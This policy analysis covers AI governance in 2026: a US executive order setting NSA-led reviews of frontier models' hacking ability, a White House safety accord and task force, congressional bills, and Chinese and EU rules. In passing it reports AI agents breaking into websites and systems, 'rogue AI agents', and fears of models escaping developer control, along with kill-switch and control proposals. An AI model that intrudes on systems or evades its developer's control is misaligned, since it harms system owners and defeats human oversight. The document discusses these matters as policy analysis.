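President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order therefore combines rivalry framing with hazard framing.

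The order covers only one hazard, hacking. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that resisted its developer's control, would fall outside the order unless it also exceeded the hacking threshold.

For a developer that takes part, the review works as follows:

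1. The developer asks whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen their defenses.

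The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not state how long they may have it before the public does. The total delay could therefore exceed 30 days.

Trump told the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design this process. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, has only a consulting role, and the NSA director does not have to consult it before designating a model. Congress made nearly the opposite choice for government computers in the Computer Security Act of 1987, giving the civilian agency the decision and the NSA an advisory role.

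The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or other mandatory approval before release. It gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA director would have to sue under some other law.

Framing AI as a race with China probably shortened the review. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Lawfare, and the loudest public objection was that this would slow American developers in that race. Trump postponed the signing in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days. Some critics worried instead that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. But the draft already contained the clause ruling out licensing, so that worry is a weaker explanation for the shorter window than the argument about China.

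The Congressional Research Service notes that a 30-day review may be too short to find some risks, that developers may decline to take part, and that the order provides no new money. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore judges how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are while the wider security establishment is eager to use them.

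### A framework the public could not read

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

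*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers had seen the framework while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it published. A small company that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether to prepare for a review, whereas a large one can plan its release around the 30 days.

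Security explains only part of this secrecy. There is good reason to classify the NSA's test questions, since an attacker could learn from them. But the order classifies only the testing process and does not require officials to hide the rules for taking part. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

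The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department have federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. Using the research centers would improve the decisions without making them public, because the centers would also work in secret and security officials would still make the final decisions.

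Members of Congress had to ask for basic information. On August 4, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Classification alone did not prevent officials from explaining the standards to Warner, since Congress often oversees secret programs through its intelligence committees.

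### Why Conner calls it licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now controls the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. He says several steps created this power, and the most important was the June order against Anthropic, which showed other companies what could happen if they displeased the government.

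OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is his best example. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the company released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. Axios reported on July 8, 12 days after the limited release, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, although no law required the company to wait for approval.

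Conner sees a stark contradiction between these events and the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The two are legally compatible, because the clause limits only what the executive order authorizes, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law against Anthropic. But the clause gives developers little protection if officials can achieve the same effect under another law.

People with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, calls the order an involuntary approval system in practice. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* sees the order as another case of Trump governing through broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rules, and disputes that it was a change of direction. Kristian Stout of ICLE praised the order for not requiring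 every model to get a "federal permission slip," but he too feared that officials could become gatekeepers and favor established companies.

"Licensing" describes the effect on Anthropic and OpenAI in June well, but it suggests a more orderly process than there was. An applicant for an ordinary license knows the criteria, receives a formal decision and can usually appeal. Both cases also happened before the administration finished the framework, so they show how officials treated two companies without settled rules. The clearest evidence that the system is voluntary would be officials doing nothing after a developer declined the review and released a covered model anyway.

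Conner worries most about abuse. Officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. These cases are hypothetical, but they would be hard to detect because the rules are unpublished. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision.

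### The accord and the task force

By September, public debate had shifted from what hackers could do with AI to what AI systems might do on their own. AI agents had broken into public websites and systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that the companies' products could threaten human survival. On September 29, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced what he called a "morally binding" agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

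The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations." Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," and his adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start."

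On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office coordinates the spy agencies and does not regulate companies. One vice chair is Emil Michael, the defense official who had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the memo declaring it a supply chain risk. But another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

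The task force must both limit regulation and press companies on safety. One of its stated purposes is to prevent "overregulation," and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report should arrive in February 2027. The task force also told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

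The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the task force met the six signatories, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
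| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways," according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They respond to the danger that developers could lose control of their models, which the June order did not address. But the promises are voluntary, and the companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish. How much the audits restrain developers depends on what the auditors may examine, who reads the results, and what happens after a bad result.

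The accord is therefore weaker than California's law, SB 53, which requires incident reports and carries penalties. It could become stronger if a regulator enforced it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it might be able to act against a company that announced an audit and never held one. Ferguson's place on the task force makes such action slightly more plausible, but missing a deadline would not in itself expose a company to it.

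### What the bills would do

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposals on frontier models would put very different bodies in charge.

| Proposal | Who would make the main decisions | What developers would face |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | The NSA, alongside a risk board based at NIST | Handing over model weights at least 21 days before release, with daily fines |
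| Warner's later bill | An AI Safety Board | Government access 45 days before release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | A federal testing program |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | Published safety frameworks, and no state laws on AI development for three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A required "kill switch" and possible shutdown orders |
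| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government | A duty of care and a possible ban on releasing an unsafe model, with state laws overridden |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Congress, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |

The sponsors mainly framed AI as a hazard. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to Senate leaders that swarms of rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger to computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the employees' warnings also revived older proposals such as the kill-switch bill.

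Members of Congress who framed AI as a hazard still disagreed about which agency should be in charge. Warner's first bill would give a security agency the model itself, the most valuable thing an AI company owns (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, wants the Commerce Department to do the work in public so that it is not "buried inside the national security apparatus." Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which is formally civilian but also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Their program would look specifically for loss of control, a hazard that the June order leaves out.

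The bills also differ in how much they would restrain a developer. Warner's first bill would fine a company at least $100,000 for each day it leaves an unregistered or unshared model on the market. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, a small sum for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The access requirement would matter more than the minimum fine, though a court could impose a larger fine. The FRONTIER Act mostly asks developers to publish their own frameworks, and because it limits state laws, it could reduce restraint overall.

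Trahan and Obernolte had earlier published a broader discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would define acceptable protection against catastrophe partly by a model's expected benefits. The draft thus weighs even catastrophic AI risks against other goods, as ordinary legislation usually does with risks.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a more even trade. The government would gain the power to stop a dangerous release, and companies would owe the public a duty of care. In return, companies would no longer have to follow a different AI law in each state. The state laws would disappear immediately, so whether the trade would increase restraint depends on how often officials used the new power.

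The strictest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Reason, their bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits that might lead to superintelligence. It is the only one of these proposals that would have Congress itself make the most important decision. Under the others, lawmakers would write the rules and executive officials would apply them when deciding on each model's release. If Congress had passed one of those, companies and courts would have had a public standard to hold officials to.

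### What the opponents said

House Speaker Mike Johnson came closest to opposing regulation solely because of competition with China. He said in September that AI companies could "self-regulate," and that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). That argument addresses the Sanders-Casar ban but hardly applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies keep building while they published their safety plans. Johnson also thought that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, so competition was not his only reason.

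On September 14, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He said that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry and that Xi Jinping would do nothing to hinder AI in China. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. This last argument is more about who should hold power than about China, because a president who can restrain a company when he chooses has little reason to want a law that tells him how to do it.

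Other Republicans gave less dramatic reasons. John Barrasso, the party's second-ranking senator, cited the short timetable and other priorities. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to set its own rules first, some of which Congress could later put into law. Senators said AI regulation had received little attention at their party's weekly policy lunch, though several of them had just expressed alarm about it.

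Democrats and safety advocates also opposed parts of the bills, usually because they considered them too weak. Some disliked the FRONTIER Act because it limited state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, found senators divided in September over how far a law should go. They were bargaining over its strength and its effect on state laws, much as they had during the 2025 fight over a moratorium.

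Two bills failed because one senator objected to each. Ted Cruz blocked Warner's AI Safety Board bill in late September, and Rand Paul blocked a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, and around the same time it passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

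Such an objection is poor evidence that security framing works, because a senator can object without persuading anybody. Cruz had often warned about losing to China, but he also chaired the Commerce Committee and was helping to write a competing bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He would therefore have had an ordinary reason to stop another bill from passing without debate.

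### Displacement or deadlock?

The timing suggests that the accord did not cause the deadlock. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass a bill before the elections was nearly gone. They reported that the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled on the morning of September 29, hours before the companies signed the accord (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party can usually supply alone. The House then left for a six-week recess, although some Democrats had asked it to stay until it passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

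The White House's activity may still have reduced the pressure on Congress. Johnson and Trump had said by September 15 that they were summoning the AI executives, so lawmakers knew some kind of response was coming. After the meeting, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Hawley, however, welcomed the administration's informal testing and wanted a law that would "put a little more process around it."

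Security claims also gave Congress more to do. New bipartisan proposals appeared within days of the employees' warnings, which is closer to what Andrew Neal found in Britain than to the original theory of securitization. Solender points out that the American parties cooperate most often during crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. A frightening event can therefore bring an issue to the legislature instead of taking it away, but it doesn't guarantee enough votes to pass a bill.

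Ordinary deadlock and presidential opposition are enough to explain why Congress passed no law. Trump opposed binding rules, his party's leaders controlled the schedule in both chambers, and supporters of regulation disagreed about state laws. Framing AI as a matter of international rivalry gave opponents a respectable argument, but they would very probably have opposed the bills without it, since they also cited innovation, self-regulation and the legislative calendar.

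Security framing helps explain what the executive did while Congress was stuck. Without it, the natural place for the reviews would have been the Commerce Department's testing center, which had been doing them since before Trump took office. Instead, the NSA director decides which models the review covers, the director of national intelligence leads the task force, and the test is secret. Congress lost much of its ability to see what the executive was doing about AI, though it did not lose a power that it had been using.

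A later president could drop Executive Order 14409 and the accord without a vote, as with Biden's reporting duty. A statute, by contrast, would have bound officials as well as companies.

### After the November elections

The November 3 elections matter mainly because they determine who controls the congressional schedule. Before the vote, AI executives were preparing for a possible Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan AI committee if they won the House.

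If the leadership of one chamber changed, hearings would be much more likely than laws. A new committee chair could call officials to explain the framework and demand a copy without needing 60 votes or the president's signature. A binding law would need both, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress.

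The companies' first deadline falls three days before that Congress meets, and the task force's report is due a few weeks later. If the administration shares the framework and the auditors' findings when committees ask for them, the secrecy of 2026 will look like a temporary gap in oversight. If it refuses on security grounds, that would be better evidence of displacement than anything in the deadlocked votes, because officials would be using security to stop lawmakers who were trying to decide.

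## Security and AI regulation in China and Europe

China treats AI as a security matter and also regulates it closely, whereas American politicians often treated security and regulation as competing goals. The European Union (EU) regulates commercial AI closely but exempts military and national-security uses from its main AI law. If security framing always moved decisions away from civilian bodies or loosened limits on developers, the same should happen in both China and the EU.

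### Who securitizes AI in China

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) applies securitization theory to official Chinese statements about AI. He concludes that the central government is the securitizing actor and that its audiences are local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The US Senate mattered as an audience in the fight over state AI laws because of its votes, whereas Beijing needs local officials to fund AI projects and companies to build the technology. It uses security language to tell them that AI is a national priority.

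Zeng attributes the security language to China's historical anxieties about its technology, tension with other great powers, and the need to protect Communist Party rule, or "regime security." Regime security gives the government a reason to restrain its own companies. A chatbot that helped people criticize the Party or organize a protest would threaten the regime even if it strengthened China against the United States.

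Official statements show what the government wants its audiences to accept, but not whether they accept it. Adam Bartley describes growing pressure on local governments and private firms to align with national security goals. However, *State, Society, and Market* (2025) disputes the common view that Chinese AI governance is monolithic. The development of the generative AI rules supports that objection, because regulators published a strict draft in April 2023 and softened it considerably that summer after companies and scholars commented.

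### Whom the Chinese rules restrain

China introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. In a student thesis, *The Ideological Infrastructure of Chinese AI*, Amiel treats these rules as an early, integrated regime. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, a government agency that is also the office of a Party commission.

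A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep it from producing content that endangers national security or calls for overthrowing the state. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. This process delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

The generative AI rules do not apply to a company or laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore limit what a chatbot may say much more than what a developer may build. They would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control during internal research, although such a model could be far more dangerous than a chatbot that discussed a banned subject.

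Some of the rules protect users as well as the regime. The algorithm rules, for example, let people turn off personalized recommendations. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration issued rules on AI services that imitate human personalities for sustained emotional interaction. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen switched off their customized agents by July 15, when the rules took effect, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Few American AI rules have made large companies withdraw popular features so quickly.

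China's government faces much weaker limits on its own use of AI than companies that offer public chatbots do. *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng, 2020) describes AI as part of a package of digital technologies that the regime uses to govern. The rules on public chatbots do little to restrain that use.

China's rules for AI developers are public and binding, but companies and users have few ways to challenge the regulator. Users can complain to the authorities, and companies have a formal right to sue over a particular penalty. But China's Administrative Litigation Law does not let anyone ask a court to strike down a ministry's rules, and the courts answer to the Party. A developer that thought a security assessment was unfair would usually do better to negotiate than to sue.

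### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the country's list of export restrictions. Chinese law sorts technologies into three groups, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need the commerce ministry's approval to export restricted ones, and only have to register contracts for the rest.

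The draft would prohibit exports of certain models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of powerful agents designed for defense or critical infrastructure. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, lists three conditions, any one of which would make a large model's core technology restricted:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations in computing it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
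- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

The first number also appears in Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53, where it triggers duties to report or publish safety information, while in the Chinese draft it triggers a license requirement for sending technology abroad. The third condition is unusual because it depends on competitors, so a model could stop meeting it without changing if better foreign models appeared.

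The exemptions are broad. Technology made public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, ranks in the top ten but would be exempt because anyone can already download its weights. Foreigners could also keep using restricted Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A company would need permission to install such a model on a foreign customer's computers, but not to run it for that customer on servers in China. The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite position in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a license before foreigners could use its hosted models.

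Officials gave reasons that fit both hazard and rivalry framing. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson warned that AI that writes and alters malware by itself could endanger China and the rest of humanity if non-state groups or malicious organizations obtained it. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country. Analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed the need to keep core technologies from leaving China.

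The Manus case makes the second motive easier to believe. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. 荣 thinks the case helped bring about the new controls. The sale would have given an American company valuable Chinese technology, but the product was an office assistant and had little to do with malware.

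AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that public comments were due by November 15 and that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. The export list was still a draft in early December. Like American export law, it would restrict who receives a technology but not how powerful a model a domestic company may build.

Even so, the procedure was more open than the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, although the United States is more democratic than China. The Chinese ministries published most of their thresholds in advance and asked for comments, whereas Lutnick's letter was private and took effect immediately.

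### What Europe leaves out of its AI law

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 through its ordinary legislative procedure, which requires the elected Parliament and the national governments to agree. The Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and border control. It also regulates general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

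Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, even if a private company built them. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to city police, the system it sells to the police must comply with the act, but a version built only for the army is exempt. A frontier developer therefore cannot exempt a model it sells to everyone by also selling it to a military.

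The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organization with 46 member states, included a similar exemption in its 2024 convention on AI. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations. The convention also excludes national defense.

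The AI Act's preamble sets out the governments' case for the EU exemption. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and international law is better suited than product regulation to governing the use of lethal force. Security agencies also have particular operational needs. For example, an intelligence service could hardly publish a description of the system it uses to find foreign spies.

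These are good reasons to keep such systems out of a law that mostly regulates products, but not for national parliaments to leave them without comparable rules. European law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so a developer that objected to them would have to rely mainly on its contracts, as Anthropic did in the United States.

### Uses that escape the rules

In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) argue that the national security exemption lets governments avoid oversight by labeling a system as a security tool. They work for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group. One of their examples is France, which since 2015 has used algorithms to search communications data for signs of terrorism. In 2024 it authorized an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. The public knows little about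 how these systems work or what safeguards they have.

The clearest example of a dubious security claim comes from Spain, where the government used a program called BOSCO to decide who qualified for help with electricity bills. When the civic group Civio asked for the source code in 2018, officials refused, partly on national security grounds. The Supreme Court rejected that reason in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia also cited national security when it refused to let its equality commissioner examine an algorithm used in social services.

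Both cases predate the AI Act's application, and Serbia is not an EU member. They show that governments can stretch the meaning of national security, but not that they have done so under this exemption. Two of the critics' other examples, facial recognition against protesters in Hungary and AI cameras at the Paris Olympics, are even weaker evidence because neither government invoked national security.

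Courts could limit national security claims. The EU's highest court has ruled that governments may order the indiscriminate retention of communications data only for a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable," and only for a limited time. Prabu and Wisniak want courts to apply that test to AI, but judges may not extend a rule about telephone and internet records to a different technology.

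These examples concern how governments use AI, so they provide little evidence about limits on frontier developers. The exemption weakens restraint on the state and its specialized suppliers but leaves most duties on commercial developers in place.

### Security inside a commercial law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, deliberately left military AI out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, examined the Act while lawmakers were still negotiating it and found that security concerns entered the politics around it anyway, because the same AI can have civilian and military uses.

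He saw two ways this happened. Inside Europe, the Commission proposed banning most real-time facial recognition in public places but made exceptions for the police. Internationally, some Americans argued that Europe should give up its separate approach to AI and join an alliance against China. Such an alliance would encourage common transatlantic rules but make it harder to agree on standards with the rest of the world. It would also make Europe's large market less useful in bargaining, because military strength would matter more.

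Mügge considered the outcome undecided. His definition of securitization is looser than the Copenhagen School's, since it covers any preference for a security perspective over others and does not require an emergency. By that definition, the exceptions for police count as securitization, even though a legislature debated and passed them. Sander (2026), in *Constructing Security for the Twin Transitions*, is concerned that EU law treats security in ways that legitimize harm to people such as migrants at the EU's borders.

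Europe kept its own approach. The AI Act became law and placed binding duties on both American and European developers. Security later became more prominent, and in July 2026 the Commission presented a cybersecurity plan for AI while Europe depended on American models (Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026)). But the Commission's AI Office, a civilian regulator, still supervised the most capable models.

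### Europe's delay was about competitiveness

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's most important duties. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for high-risk systems built into products will apply from August 2, 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, cites late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" in a statement published by the EEAS as *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither gave national security as the reason for the delay.

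The Greens and the Left suspected outside pressure, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail," according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Several groups further to the right thought the changes did not go far enough. The word "competitive" may also reflect a fear of falling behind American and Chinese companies. But losing sales is not a threat to national survival, and lawmakers made the change through the ordinary procedure, with amendments and public votes.

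The same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it strengthened the AI Office's supervision of products built on a developer's own general-purpose model. It did not delay the duties for the most capable models. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, and by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

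### Two systems and the question of cause

| Measure | Venue | Stringency for developers | Reviewability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on public AI services | Cyberspace Administration, under Party leadership | High for public services, low for internal research | Low: public rules, but little chance of a successful challenge |
| China's draft export controls | Commerce and science ministries | No limit on building models, but licenses or bans for some transfers abroad | Mixed: public draft and comments, but weak courts |
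| EU rules on general-purpose models | Parliament and national governments, then the Commission | Moderate: safety duties and possible fines, but no license | High: public law and independent courts |
| Security uses that the EU exempts | National governments | None under the AI Act | Often low, depending on national law |

Security framing does not always loosen limits on AI developers, since it has not done so in China. Governments can also loosen these limits without a security argument, as Europe did when it delayed major duties for economic reasons.

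Comparing only China and the EU cannot establish how much security framing shaped their AI rules, because the two also differ in their courts, elections, and companies. China already had strict controls on the internet and the press, so its government would probably have regulated chatbots even if it had never called AI a strategic technology. The EU already regulated products and personal data in detail, and it had no leading AI industry like America's to protect.

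Changes within one system are more informative because more of the background stays the same. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has moved between control and growth since 2017 as leaders' views of the country's technological and economic position changed. Regime security mattered throughout, so it cannot by itself explain those shifts. If leaders relax rules when they think China is behind, rivalry may weaken restraint in Beijing much as critics say it does in Washington. But a weak economy could also lead them to relax rules, and the two conditions often coincide.

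Europe's different treatment of high-risk systems and frontier models is similarly ambiguous. Lawmakers may have kept the frontier duties on schedule because they feared cyberattacks and loss of control. But those duties were also easier to apply on time, because the Commission already had a code of practice for them in 2025, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.
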